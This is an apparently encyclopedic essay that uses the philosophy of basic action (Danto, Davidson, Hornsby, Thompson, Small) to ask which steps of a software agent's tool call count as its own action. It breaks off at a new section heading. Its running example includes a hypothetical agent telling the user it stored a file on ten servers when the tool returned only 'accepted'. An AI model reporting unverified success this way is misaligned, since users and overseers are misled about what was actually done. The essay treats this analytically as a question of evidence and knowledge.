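# Basic actions, tool calls and what a software agent can know it is doing

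## What happens when a software agent calls a tool?

A software agent of the kind now in wide use consists of a language model and a *harness*, which is ordinary code that lets the model's text operate other programs. The model only produces text. When the text has a certain form, the harness treats it as an instruction, runs the program it names, and returns the result to the model as more text. The structured piece of text that names a program and its arguments is a *tool call*. Agents search the web, edit files and send email in this way. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sums up the arrangement as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness".

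The philosophy of action studies the difference between doing something and having something happen to you. Philosophers have long observed that people do most things by doing other things, as when someone lights a room by pressing a switch, and that people usually know what they are doing without having to look. They developed both ideas for creatures with bodies. A software agent has no limbs or eyes, so it acts by writing and learns the results by reading. There is no established debate about which of its actions are direct, or what it can know about them before it receives any report. Any answer has to be argued from texts that philosophers and engineers wrote for other purposes.

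Words such as "knows" and "intends" are provisional when applied to software. They refer to what would be knowledge or intention if a person were in the agent's place, and they leave open whether the agent has either, or is an agent in the full sense. Engineers also dispute this kind of vocabulary. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to calling the text that a model writes before its answer "thinking", partly because some models trained on solution steps swapped between unrelated problems did as well as models trained on the correct steps, or better. But they exempt tool calls from this criticism, because a call commits the system to something outside the model and so must have a meaning outside the model too. Other programs therefore determine what a call means, whether or not there is a mind behind it.

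Suppose a user asks an agent to store a file, ledger.csv, on ten servers. The agent makes one call to a tool named "replicate", which takes a file and a number of copies, and the tool returns only "accepted". The agent knows it has written a call. It may also have requested ten copies, and it may have made them. Several programs stand between the written call and the disks, and each of these three descriptions depends on a different number of those programs working.

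### From the context to a finished text

The model has only its training and its *context* to go on. The context is the text that the harness supplies before the model writes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what it contains for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent: general instructions, a list of tools, which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current working directory, and finally the user's request. The list of tools gives each tool's name, a description in plain English and the arguments it takes, but not its code. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company's model Claude receives only this outline and, later, the result. So the agent in the example relies on a description that a programmer wrote, perhaps "Copies a file to the given number of servers". If the program only places copying jobs in a queue, the context may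 not reveal that.

Software cuts the context into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Other software then draws one token according to those probabilities, which is the step called *sampling*, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again. Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, a paper on agents that operate mobile phones, write the probability of a whole text as a product. With c for the context and y for a text of n tokens, it is

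P(y | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Suppose the agent has written the tool's name, the file, and the label for the number of copies, and the model now gives the token "10" a probability of 0.97 and the token "1" a probability of 0.02. In about 97 runs out of a hundred, the call will ask for ten copies, and in about two it will ask for one and still be well-formed. The context and the model are the same in all these runs, so the random draw settles which call the agent makes. The chosen token then becomes part of the sequence, and every later factor in the product depends on it, so the rest of the text can fit the number drawn.

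### From the text to an action

The finished text y may hold a good deal besides the call: some reasoning, a remark to the user, formatting. Beechey and colleagues therefore distinguish it from the action a that the surrounding system can execute, and they connect the two by a parser, a program that picks the command out of the text:

a = ξ(y).

In their own system, the action a is typically a tap or a swipe on a screen. In the running example, it is the instruction to run "replicate" with ledger.csv and the number 10. The parser ξ is deterministic, so the same text always gives the same action, but different texts can also give the same action. An agent might write two sentences of explanation before its call, or none, and ξ would return the same a.

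Beechey and colleagues define ξ as yielding an action for every possible text, which is a convenience of the notation. In Codex, as Bolin explains, the model's output is sometimes a request for a tool and sometimes just a message to the user. For tool calls, it is therefore better to let ξ be a partial function, one with no value for some texts, so that a text y can exist without an action a. The agent might write "I am now copying the file to ten servers" and include no call. It might leave out a bracket in the list of arguments, or reach its output length limit halfway through the call. In each case there is a text, and arguably an intention, but the harness has nothing to execute. Anthropic makes the same distinction, noting that a model can describe sending an email or writing a file but needs a tool to do either.

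*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's possible outputs into free text, which leaves the environment unchanged, and actions, which fetch information or change something. Actions are usually enclosed in special markers. Because outputs are classified by their form, even an earnest promise to copy a file counts as free text if it lacks the markers, while a call that has them counts as an action even if it was made carelessly.

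### From the action to its effect

A parsed action may still not be executed. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. Van Duijn and colleagues describe agents that stop for confirmation before making a payment or sending an important email. Codex confines its own shell tool, which runs commands on the user's machine, to a restricted area called a sandbox. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from outside suppliers, which must enforce their own limits. If "replicate" is such a tool, whether the call is executed may depend on rules that are not in the agent's context.

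The tool may also reject a call. If the call gives the number of copies as the word "ten" where the tool requires a numeral, the parser will find the call but the tool will not run. Whether the agent learns of the rejection depends on the system's design. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* separates failures that are returned to the model from protocol-level failures, which never reach it. Invalid arguments could be treated as protocol-level failures until a revision, Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, had them returned to the model so that it could correct its call and try again. Before that change, an agent could make a call that failed and receive no text reporting the failure.

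If nothing stops the call, a program other than the model runs it. According to Anthropic, the model "never runs anything on its own", whether the tool runs on the customer's computer or on Anthropic's servers. The call may not run immediately. If Claude calls a customer-side tool and a server-side tool at the same time, the server-side call waits until the customer's program has returned the result of the other call.

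The *effect* is the change outside the model and its context that the call brings about, here ten files on ten disks. It is curiously hard to find in the formal accounts. Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026), in *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling*, put the whole passage from call to result in one line:

F(α) = R⁻¹(A(R(α))).

The model's text is α. R parses it into values that a program can use, A is the function that the tool runs on those values, and R⁻¹ turns whatever A returns back into text, which is then added to the context. Jia and colleagues call this addition the "side effect" of the call. Programmers more often use the phrase for something a function does to the world besides returning a value, such as writing a file. The equation has no symbol for effects of that kind, which is reasonable in a theory of contexts. But it means that A could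 copy the file ten times, three times or never, and F(α) would be the same as long as A returned the same value.

Defining an action's effect requires a term for the state of the world, which Zhang and colleagues provide. An action a in state s leads, with some probability, to a new state s′, and the agent receives an observation O(s′) that shows only part of s′. The effect is the difference between s and s′. Suppose there are three possible new states, one with ten copies, one with three and one with none. If O(s′) is "accepted" for all three, the agent cannot tell from the observation which state resulted, so it can have performed a without knowing whether a had any effect.

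### The returned observation and the next turn

The *returned observation* is the text that the harness places in the context after a call. An agent may have several calls under way at once, so the observation carries a label showing which call it belongs to. The harness can also add a marker to show that a call has failed. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes both the label and the marker. In the example, the observation has no failure marker, and its content is the word "accepted".

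"Accepted" is a realistic reply, since web servers have a standard one with that name, status code 202. *2××* defines it as meaning that the request "might or might not eventually be acted upon". It is a separate question how much such a reply is worth as evidence, compared with an error message or a fresh reading of the disks.

The harness then queries the model again. Bolin points out that in Codex the new context begins with the old one, unchanged, followed by the call and its result. So the model now receives the agent's own call as tokens in its input, just as it receives the user's request and the tool's reply. Once the conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, and the agent continues from a condensed version of what it did.

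The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another call. Suppose the message is "I have stored ledger.csv on ten servers". The turn ends because the model made no further call, and it would have ended even if no server held a copy. The agent could have made a second call to list the copies before reporting, but the loop does not require one.

### What the agent has done, and what it can say of it

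People often do one thing by doing another. A woman lights a room by pressing a switch, and she presses the switch by moving her finger. The relation runs in one direction, since she does not move her finger by lighting the room. If the bulb is dead, she has still pressed the switch. There must also be something she can do directly, because if she could do each thing only by first doing another, she would never begin. An action she does not do by doing something else is a *basic action*, and philosophers disagree about which actions qualify. In the running example, the agent requests ten copies by writing a call, and if it makes the copies, it does so by requesting them.

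A person knows her action without observation when her knowledge of what she is doing does not come from perceiving it or inferring it from evidence. Someone writing a cheque during a power cut, for example, can say at once that she is making out a cheque for fifty pounds, while a friend would need a torch to find that out. But she cannot say with the same authority whether the pen has any ink in it. She knows what she is writing in a different way from how she knows whether there are marks on the paper, though in good light she rarely has reason to notice the difference.

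The agent is like the woman writing in the dark, except that it also receives its own writing back as text to read. "I wrote a call for ten copies" remains true whatever the harness, the tool or the servers did next. It is harder to say whether the agent knows this as the woman knows what she is writing, or as her friend does, by reading it with the torch.

Whether "I requested ten copies" is true depends on more than the text y. The text gives the file and the number, but a request also has to go somewhere, and that depends on the parser and on whoever could have refused permission. "Request" is also ambiguous. Someone whose letter is lost in the post has made a request in the sense of sending one, but not in the stricter sense that requires it to arrive. The reply "accepted" is some evidence of a request in the stricter sense, since a call that never left the harness would probably not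 have received that reply.

The reply does not support the claim "I made ten copies." The agent would have received the same word whether the copying had finished or had not yet begun. The agent may have made all ten copies, intentionally and with one call. If so, it has done what the user asked but does not yet have grounds to say so.

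## What makes an action basic?

Philosophers agree that an agent does not do a basic action by doing something else, but they explain the word "by" in different ways. Arthur Danto took it to express a causal relation between two actions. Donald Davidson thought that when someone does one thing by doing another, there is only one action, a movement of the body, which people describe in several ways. Jennifer Hornsby connected the word with what an agent needs to know to act. On all three accounts, raising an arm in the ordinary way is basic, but the accounts differ on whether tying a shoelace is.

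### Three ways to understand "by"

In "What We Can Do" (1963) and "Basic Actions" (1965), Danto proposed that an action is basic if no other action of the same agent causes it. On his view, a man who moves a stone by moving his hand performs two actions. Moving his hand is basic, but moving the stone is not, because moving his hand causes it.

In *Agency* (1971), Davidson objected that this confuses an action with its result. When a man closes a door by moving his hand, the movement causes the door to close, but it does not cause him to close it. Davidson's main example is a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. If the movement of her hand caused a second action, the killing, she would still have something to do after moving her hand. But she has nothing left to do, and the poison takes effect without her. To kill someone is to do something that causes his death, and the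 queen did that in moving her hand. So the movement and the killing are one action, and "she killed the king" describes it by its result.

If Davidson is right, Danto's criterion counts far too many actions as basic. No other action of the queen's causes her to kill the king, so the killing would be basic. Most philosophers now hold that the means constitutes the further action, as raising an arm constitutes voting. Kelley, in *How to perform a nonbasic action*, argues instead that a means can cause the further action. That might restore Danto's causal relation in some cases, but not in the queen's, where there is no further action to cause.

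Danto had hoped that basic actions would help to reunite mind and body, which Descartes had separated. In *Action, Knowledge, and Representation* (1976), he declared that this programme had failed and that basic actions had therefore lost their philosophical promise. The criteria that concern other philosophers do not depend on that programme.

Davidson calls a basic action "primitive", meaning that we cannot analyse it in terms of its causal relations to other acts of the same agent. He argued that all primitive actions are bodily movements, if "movement" includes standing still, though he set aside mental acts such as deciding as a difficult case. Moving a finger is still primitive, he argued, even if people do it by contracting muscles, and perhaps contract the muscles by making something happen in the brain. Doing something that causes one's finger to move is itself moving the finger,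 so contracting the muscles is not an earlier action that causes one to move it.

He concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature", but conceded in a 1979 note that this sentence is misleading out of context. On his account, people do build dams and kill kings, by moving their bodies with the right results. Since every action is then a bodily movement, "primitive" cannot pick out a separate class of actions. It applies to an action only under a description. The queen's action is primitive when described as moving her hand, but not when described as a killing.

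By Hornsby's criterion, from her book *Actions* (1980), something is basic for an agent if the agent knows how to do it and that knowledge does not rest on knowing that she can do it by doing something else. Hornsby restates the criterion in *Knowledge and Abilities in Action* with the example of Ann, who turns on a light by flipping a switch and flips the switch by moving her finger. Ann has to know that this switch works the light, but she doesn't have to know of anything else by which she can move her finger, because she is simply able to move it.

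Hornsby originally gave a version in terms of belief too, but she came to think that belief alone cannot explain how an agent succeeds. If Ann had been wrong about the switch, her belief would still explain why she tried to turn on the light, but she would have failed.

### A shoelace and a lifted arm

When someone ties her shoelace, Danto's criterion makes moving her fingers the basic action and tying the lace a further action that the movement causes. But most people cannot describe how their fingers move when they tie a lace, and could not make the same movements without one, so it is hard to say what the basic action is.

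Davidson considered this objection to his own view and replied that the agent does know a description of her movements: she moves her body *in just the way required to tie her shoelaces*. He admitted that such descriptions are trivial, and said that their triviality guarantees there will always be one. The description mentions the effect but picks out the movement, which is all he needed. The action is primitive under the description of it as a movement of that kind, not as a tying of laces.

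This answer works as an account of causes, but it is less convincing about knowledge. A person who knows that she is moving her fingers as the laces require presumably knows it because she knows how to tie laces. Her understanding of the movement then depends on her understanding of the tying, even if the movement comes first in the series of events. By Hornsby's criterion, tying the lace can be basic for her, but it is not basic for a child who still has to remember to make a loop, pass the other lace around it and pull. It can become basic for the child with practice.

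Someone whose right arm is numb might lift it with her left hand. By Danto's criterion, raising the right arm is not basic, because she makes it happen by another action. Davidson's definition of the primitive does not make the action primitive under this description either, although the short version of his criterion, "basic actions are bodily movements", seems to count it as basic because her right arm is part of her body and it moves. Here "she raised her right arm" describes the movement of her left arm by its result, just as "she killed the king" describes the movement of the queen's hand. So a description can mention the body without being one under which the action is primitive.

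Hornsby's criterion leads to the same verdict for a different reason. Most people can simply raise their right arm, and they also know that they can raise it by lifting it with the left. Whether the action is basic depends on which of these two kinds of knowledge the person used. An observer who saw only the right arm might not be able to tell which kind it was.

The accounts agree about the arm because the left arm's movement both causes the right arm to rise and is the means the agent has in mind. With the shoelace, the finger movements that cause the knot need not be means the agent has in mind. Danto and Davidson look for the point where a causal series begins with the agent, while Hornsby looks for the point where the agent needs no further knowledge of means. If we trace a skilled person's action back through its means, we can reach Hornsby's point well before the movements of single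 fingers.

On Hornsby's view, a basic action can be as complex as walking. A walker lifts one leg and then the other, but she does not lift the right leg because she has worked out that it is the right leg's turn. Similarly, someone who learned a dance routine motion by motion may be able to perform it after forgetting the list. As Hornsby puts it, the things one is simply able to do need not be simple things. Other achievements, such as making an omelette, have parts that require separate knowledge. One has to find a bowl, break eggs and whisk them, and might know how to do any of these without knowing how to do the others. To find what is basic in such cases, one has to look at each part in turn.

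### Why there must be something basic

Small (2018), in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, gives a careful version of the argument that nobody could begin to act without basic actions. He calls know-how *practicable* if the person who has it can put it into practice. In his example, a person knows that one makes a Gibson by mixing a martini and adding a cocktail onion. But if she does not know how to mix a martini, this knowledge is not practicable.

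1. Suppose someone knows how to do C only in the sense that she knows she can do C by doing B. She can put this knowledge into practice only if she also has practicable knowledge of how to do B.
2. Her knowledge of how to do B may have the same form: she can do B by doing A. Then she can put it into practice only if she has practicable knowledge of how to do A.
3. The same holds for A, and for anything else that she knows how to do only by doing another thing.
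4. So if all her know-how had this form, she could put none of it into practice.
5. But people do put their know-how into practice.
6. So some know-how is directly practicable, without depending on knowledge of how to do something else. A basic action is the exercise of such know-how.

Hornsby's older version of the argument, which concerns belief, warned that an agent would otherwise need indefinitely many beliefs about means. Small's version does not depend on the absurdity of knowing infinitely many things. Even a person with an infinite store of such knowledge could not act on it, because each piece would be practicable only if the next one was. Similarly, a line of people who can each lend only what the next person lends them will never produce any money, however long the line is.

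The argument shows that some know-how is directly practicable, but not which actions it is know-how for, so it does not settle whether moving one's fingers or tying one's shoelaces is basic. It also does not show that a basic action has no parts, or that its parts are not means to the whole. The argument concerns the knowledge an agent needs in order to act, and an action that needs no further knowledge may still have a good deal of structure.

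Many philosophers have nevertheless supposed that practical reasoning stops where basic action begins. Small collects several examples of this picture and calls it the *default view*. Berent Enç held that once a person has formed the intention to tie her shoelace, lower systems can carry it out without further reasoning. Helen Steward wrote that a practised typist's fingers do the work by themselves. Kieran Setiya described a pianist for whom playing C sharp has become basic and who no longer has any idea how her fingers are moving, except perhaps from memory. These philosophers disagree about whether the small movements are the agent's own actions, but they agree that her intention does not extend to them.

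### The pushed stone

Michael Thompson's *Life and Action* (2008) contains an argument that seems to leave no room for basic actions. Suppose a man intentionally pushes a stone eight metres along a path. To do this, he must push it four metres, to the halfway point. As he sets off, it is as true that he is pushing it to the halfway point as that he is pushing it to the end. Thompson asks how we can deny that he is doing the first intentionally if he is doing the second intentionally. If a curtain hid the rest of the path, an onlooker could ask why he was pushing the stone to the halfway point, and he could answer that he was pushing it to the end.

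He therefore pushes the stone through the first half in order to push it the whole way. But the first half has its own halfway point, and so does the first quarter. For every whole number n, there is an opening segment 8/2ⁿ metres long, and none of these segments is the shortest. If the man pushes the stone through each segment by pushing it through a shorter one, he never performs a basic action. Thompson thought the argument applied to limbs as well as stones, since a person who raises an arm moves it from one position to another. Small points out that the argument does not require movement, since someone who waits for a bus from noon until 12:07 has also waited until 12:02, apparently for the same purpose.

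Douglas Lavin developed this argument in "Must There Be Basic Action?" (2013) and concluded that basic action is "not action at all". He objects that if an agent's practical thinking does not extend to the stages of an action that takes time, such as tying a shoelace, she can only find out how it is going by observing it, as someone else might. More broadly, Lavin is arguing against what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* calls the "additive" conception, on which an action consists of simpler components, such as a bodily event and a mental state that causes it. Such an account requires events at the most basic level that are what they are independently of the agent's reasons.

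Lavin accepts that there must be basic know-how, but denies that anyone could exercise it without means and ends. His conclusion is therefore narrower than the claim that there are no basic actions. A skier who turns left, for example, has to turn somewhere and choose one of several slopes. She may have no general procedure for turning, but on this occasion she takes particular means. So Lavin can accept the regress argument, at least in Small's form, while rejecting the default view.

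Setiya replies to Thompson that the man does not care whether the stone passes through the halfway point. He foresees that it will, but this is no more a means to anything he wants than the noise of a gun is a means to hitting the target. This is plausible if the halfway point happens to be the spot where somebody died and the man is indifferent to that, but less plausible if "halfway" means only halfway along his own path. One can fit a silencer to a gun, as Small observes, but one cannot travel the whole path without travelling its first half. The bus is an even clearer case, because nobody can get from noon to 12:07 without passing through 12:02.

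Small also brings out a weakness in the idea that the first half is a means. Learning that one can make an omelette by breaking eggs might help someone who does not know how, but learning that one can make it by doing the first part of making an omelette would help nobody. Likewise, the man must do the opening segment of a push, but knowing this gives him no idea how. So Thompson's series of ever smaller pushes is not a series of ever more basic pieces of know-how, which is what the regress argument was about, though the man may still push the stone halfway intentionally.

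### Actions and activity

Hornsby instead questions whether the segments are actions at all. *Basic Activity* distinguishes an action, a completed event such as Jones's buttering of the toast, from the activity Jones is engaged in while he is still buttering it. Unlike actions, ongoing activity cannot be counted, though one can ask how long it lasted. One could mark off any number of overlapping stretches in a film of Jones, but he is buttering toast throughout and does not do a new thing in each stretch.

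She illustrates the difference with four runners. Ann sets out to run a mile and twists her ankle on the way, so she was running a mile, but there is no action of her running a mile. Beth sets out to run a mile and does. Clare sets out with no distance in mind, notices after a quarter of a mile that the track has markings, and decides to make it a mile. Dawn runs until she is out of breath and happens to have covered a mile. All four ran intentionally, but only Beth and Clare ran a mile intentionally.

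Clare's case is a problem for Thompson's argument. She ran the first quarter of her mile intentionally, but not *because* she was running a mile, since she did not yet plan to run one. So an intentional action can have a first part that the agent did not do for the sake of the whole. One could reply that Clare's intentional action began only when she decided to run a mile, and that Thompson's argument applies from there. Hornsby allows that the relevant activity begins partway through, but thinks the action may still be a mile run.

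Her more general objection is that the man with the stone did not know where the intermediate points were. If someone had told him to push the stone to exactly some randomly chosen point on the path, he would have had to find out where that point was. To push the stone to the end, he needed only to be able to push it, keep track of where it was heading, and recognise the destination when he got there. The curtain in Thompson's example may make this easy to overlook, because it lets an onlooker pick out a point that the man had no reason to pick out.

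Hornsby then uses activity to explain what it means to do something "just like that". The phrase suggests an action that is over in an instant, but such an action couldn't explain how anyone does things that take time. Someone who wants to walk to the park, and knows how to walk and where the park is, can set off without working out anything else. She may have to find her way around a hole in the road, but she can do that when she comes to it. Hornsby counts an activity like this as basic because, at each moment, the person already has all the knowledge she needs for what she is doing. Buttering toast is basic for Jones in the same way. Hornsby denies that a series of means appears in his intention or his activity, though someone learning to butter toast might see one as the knife goes first along the bread and then towards the butter.

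Small thinks this leaves Lavin's complaint unanswered. An agent can safely fail to notice many details of an action, such as the exact angle of the knife. But if the movements by which Jones butters the toast are no part of his practical thinking, it is hard to see how he can know the progress of his buttering as an agent and not as a spectator. Calling the activity "thoughtful" or an exercise of skill only names what needs to be explained. Small asks for an explanation and does not claim to have shown that none is possible.

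Small's own account separates two ideas that the default view treats as one. A *basic* action is an exercise of directly practicable know-how, while a *simple* action would contain no means and ends. The regress argument requires basic actions but not simple ones, and Small doubts that any simple actions exist.

On this proposal, know-how is basic when a person can understand its parts only by knowing how to do the whole. The steps in making a cheese and pickle sandwich are not like this, since someone who has never seen a sandwich can understand buttering bread, cutting cheese and spreading pickle. A skiing manual, by contrast, may tell someone learning the short parallel turn to extend the legs explosively while leaning on the downhill pole for support, but Small, following Andrea Kern, holds that nobody really grasps what these instructions mean in practice without learning to make the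 turn. A beginner puts together steps understood separately and makes stiff turns, while an expert understands each step through the whole turn.

The expert can exaggerate the swing of her legs to teach a friend, practise the extension on its own, or press on the wrong ski to lose a race on purpose. These abilities are evidence that the steps remain in her mind. One could object that she is deliberating in these cases, but simply turns in an ordinary run. Small answers that a person who got round by some other means would not have made a short parallel turn, so anyone who intends that turn already intends a way of making it. This reply is stronger for skills with a recognised technique than for tying a shoelace, where many people would be content with any movement that left the shoe tied.

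Raising an arm is a harder case because there is no technique for it. Small answers that people learn to control their arms by learning to reach, wave and pick things up, and that a "pure" raising of the arm is an abstraction from these. This reverses Davidson's order of explanation, in which we understand tying a lace as a bodily movement with a certain result. Small holds that we learn to make the movement as part of tying the lace.

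Small's distinction seems the best way to keep what is right in both views. The regress argument shows that an agent must be able to do some things without first knowing how to do others. Thompson and Lavin give reasons to think that even these take time and have parts that matter to the agent. The two conclusions conflict only if a basic action has to be simple. It is less clear that all skilled action has as much inner structure as a parallel turn, and Hornsby's toast remains a fair example against that claim.

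### How far does action reach?

Suppose you slam your hand on a table and set off a line of dominoes that your friend has arranged. You knocked the dominoes down, but you watch them fall with the same horror as your friend. You did not watch the slam that way. Small uses this case to show that philosophers with very different views distinguish what a person really does from what merely follows from it, but draw the line in different places. Some say that all one really does is try, a view he associates with Hornsby's 1980 book. Others draw the line at bodily movement, and still others include whatever the person does intentionally.

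McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, argues for the first position from a case of paralysis. A physiotherapist asks a patient to try to move his arm, and he tries, but the arm doesn't move. The body is as much a part of nature as a weight too heavy to lift, so if "the rest is up to nature", the rest should include the arm's movement. Davidson had said that trying to do one thing may simply be doing another, as when someone tries to turn on a light by flicking a switch. This does not obviously apply to the patient, who moves nothing. But the case shows only that a person can try without moving. It takes a further argument to show that a healthy person who raises her arm does no more than the patient did, and that her muscles do the rest.

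Ford (2018), in *The Province of Human Agency*, argues against Davidson that action extends beyond the body to whatever material the agent changes intentionally. On this view, which he calls *materialism*, when someone peels an apple, the peeling of the apple is as fully part of what she does as the movement of her hand. He contrasts materialism with *volitionalism*, which restricts agency to the will, and *corporealism*, which restricts it to the body. He regards corporealism as having been the default since Davidson's essay.

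Tschögl (2024), in *Three Fronts of Intentional Action*, explains Ford's argument against corporealism. Corporealists accuse volitionalists of a kind of dualism for drawing a sharp line between the will and the body. Ford replies that corporealists draw an equally sharp line between the body and the things it moves, which ought to be objectionable if the first line is. He concludes that corporealism shares the weaknesses of both its rivals without the strengths of either, and that materialism is the only alternative to volitionalism.

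McGinn and Ford thus challenge the same boundary from opposite directions. A corporealist could answer that the body is special, since a person normally moves her hand without moving anything else in order to do so, but needs her hand to move the knife. But this claim about what is basic does not settle how far the action extends. One can agree that the woman peels the apple by moving her hand and still hold that her action extends all the way to the apple. For Ford the limit is intention, so the queen's action would reach as far as the king, whom she means to kill, while the slamming of your hand would stop short of the dominoes.

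## Which of the things a software agent does is basic?

When the agent in the running example asks for ten copies of ledger.csv, its basic action could be any of four things: computing a probability distribution over the possible next tokens, which the model does; emitting one token, such as "10"; emitting a complete tool call, which consists of many tokens; or making ten copies, if the other programs work correctly. Danto, Davidson and Hornsby were writing about people, so their criteria have to be adapted somewhat to fit these cases.

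### Four candidates

Danto's criterion, that no other action of the agent causes a basic action, applies only to what is already an action. Computing a distribution comes first at every step and seems to have no such cause, but that is not enough to make it a basic action. A nerve firing in someone's arm also meets this condition, and we do not count that among the things she does.

Davidson held that a person is the agent of an event only if what she does is intentional under some description. A software agent might intentionally write "10", but it is hard to see how it could intentionally give "10" a probability of 0.97. Davidson would presumably treat the computation like the brain events that precede a finger's movement, and say that bringing about whatever produces the token is simply writing the token. The case is even clearer by Hornsby's criterion, because if a user told the agent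 to give "10" a probability of 0.97, the agent would not know how to begin and could only write something in reply.

Emitting one token is a better candidate for a basic action. But Danto's criterion, taken literally, makes only the first token of a call basic, because emitting the earlier tokens helps to cause the agent to emit the later ones. If the agent wrote some reasoning beforehand, not even the first token is basic. Similarly, the first half of a spoken sentence helps to cause the second half, but a speaker does not utter the second half *by* uttering the first. To avoid the problem, Danto would have to count only causes that are also means, and then he would be relying on the word "by", which he had hoped to explain.

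By Hornsby's criterion, emitting a token is basic when the token is all the agent sets out to write, as when a user asks for a yes or a no. Inside a call, "10" is more like one finger movement in tying a lace. The way engineers train agents fits this comparison. In Beechey and colleagues' method, the reward arrives only with the last token of a text, and the value of each earlier token is an estimate of that eventual reward. So a model learns to emit a token for its contribution to a longer text, much as Small's skier learns to extend her legs as part of a turn. But how the ability arose does not prove that the agent understands the token through the call.

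A complete call does well on all three criteria. Emitting the tokens does not cause the agent to emit the call, because the tokens constitute the call, as raising an arm constitutes voting. Emitting the call is primitive in Davidson's sense under the description "writes text of this form". An agent that has learned the format does not need to know of any other action by which it can write a call. It does need to know the tool's name, the file and the number, but this does not count against the call being basic, since Hornsby's walker also needs to know where the park is.

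Not every model has this know-how. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested some *base* models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Google's Gemma base model was poor at naming the right tool even when the researchers supplied the start of its answer. A Qwen base model wrote calls well with or without that help. As with the child and the shoelace, the same action can be basic for one agent and not for another.

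For Danto, making the copies is not basic, because the call causes the copies. For Davidson, making the copies is the same action as writing the call, described by its result. By Hornsby's criterion, making the copies is not basic either, at least when the agent has just found the tool in a list, because the agent can make copies only if it knows that "replicate" makes them.

| What the agent does | Causal criterion (Danto) | Descriptive criterion (Davidson) | Know-how criterion (Hornsby) |
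|---|---|---|---|
| Computes a distribution | Basic only if it is an action | Not an action under this description | Not basic |
| Emits one token | Basic, if only means count as causes | Basic | Basic only if the token is all the agent sets out to write |
| Emits a complete call | Basic, with the same proviso | Basic, described as writing text | Basic for an agent that has learned the format |
| Makes the copies | Not basic | Not basic, because described by a result | Not basic with an unfamiliar tool |

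Davidson's criterion allows both the token and the call to be basic, because it applies to descriptions and emitting "10" is part of emitting the call. The choice between them depends on know-how, and on that basis the call is the better candidate.

### Random draws, grammars and broken calls

Someone might object that the model's network doesn't emit tokens, since separate software samples them from the probability distributions the network computes. If the agent is the network alone, then computing those distributions is all it does, and even a single token is an effect of that. This is a software version of the view that all a person really does is try.

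The objection draws the agent's boundary in an awkward place. It seems more natural to include the sampler in the agent, because the network's output has not settled the number of copies until the sampler draws a token, and the sampler takes its instructions only from the distribution. Engineers can also remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token (*greedy decoding*). It would be strange if changing this setting changed whether the agent was writing.

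A different difficulty arises when software restricts the draw to a *grammar*, a set of rules for what counts as a well-formed call. Before each draw, the software removes every token that would break the rules and rescales the rest. If S is the total probability of the permitted tokens, each permitted token t receives the new probability

P′(t) = P(t) / S.

Suppose the network gives the word "ten" a probability of 0.60, "10" a probability of 0.38 and "1" a probability of 0.02, but the tool accepts only numerals. S is then 0.38 + 0.02 = 0.40, and dividing by S raises "10" to 0.95 and "1" to 0.05. The rules have turned a call that would probably have failed into one that will probably succeed. If the rules permit only a closing bracket, the bracket appears regardless of what the network has computed.

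When constrained decoding permits only a bracket as the next token, it is hard to call that bracket the agent's doing. But the agent can still emit a complete call without being the source of every token in it, just as a person who fills in a printed cheque has made out the whole cheque even though the bank supplied the word "pounds". If the grammar permitted only one tool, one file and one number, however, nothing in the call would depend on the network, and the agent would not have emitted it in any interesting sense. So constrained decoding counts against treating the single token as the unit of action, but not against treating the whole call as the unit, as long as the agent determines the parts that matter.

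Without a grammar to constrain its output, the agent may leave out a bracket. It has then tried and failed to write a call, and the harness is not at fault. People can also fail at basic actions, as when a walker trips over her own feet. If the call is well-formed but the user refuses permission, however, the agent has emitted a complete call and the failure comes afterwards.

Whether a text is a call depends on something outside the text, the format that the parser accepts. If the developers changed the format overnight, the agent could write exactly what it wrote yesterday and no longer produce a call. But that convention is already in force when the agent writes, so producing a call doesn't require a further event, as making copies does.

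### Dividing a call into prefixes

Thompson's argument about the pushed stone applies to a tool call, because every stretch of the call's text from the beginning up to some token is an opening segment, or *prefix*. To emit a call of 32 tokens, the agent has to emit the first 16, and to do that it has to emit the first eight. Three more halvings reach a single token, which can't be divided further because the sampler picks a whole vocabulary entry at once. A call of n tokens therefore has only n − 1 shorter prefixes, the shortest of which is one token long, whereas the stone had no shortest push.

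Thompson's series continued because every part of a push was itself a push. The division does not continue inside the network, because parts of a computation are not emissions of tokens. The network passes its input through a stack of layers, and after half the layers it has done roughly half the computation but has not emitted anything.

Small doubted that people perform any action that has no means and ends within it. A software agent may therefore do something people can't, if outputting a single token is such an action. That would not make outputting a token basic in Hornsby's sense, because the shortest part of a performance need not be the part the agent knows how to do directly.

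Thompson would add that if the agent emits the call intentionally, it also emits each prefix intentionally. This is doubtful for many prefixes. A tokenizer might split "ledger.csv" into "led", "ger", ".c" and "sv", and nothing in the task makes the point after ".c" significant. If a user asked for exactly the first nine tokens of the call, the agent would first have to work out where the ninth one ended. Hornsby raises this objection about the randomly chosen point on the path. Other prefixes coincide with something the agent has to get right. If the agent emits the call intentionally, it presumably names the tool intentionally, and it emits the tokens of the name in doing so. A prefix can thus be intentional under the description "naming the tool" but not under the description "emitting the first nine tokens".

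Several calls can also share a prefix. The tools in Wu and colleagues' experiments included get_weather, get_news, get_stock_price and get_directions, which all begin with the token "get". Suppose someone who sees only "get" asks why the agent wrote it. "To call get_weather" is a true answer only if something in the agent had already settled on that tool when it wrote the token, because "get" alone doesn't determine which tool will be called.

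### How much does the model settle in advance?

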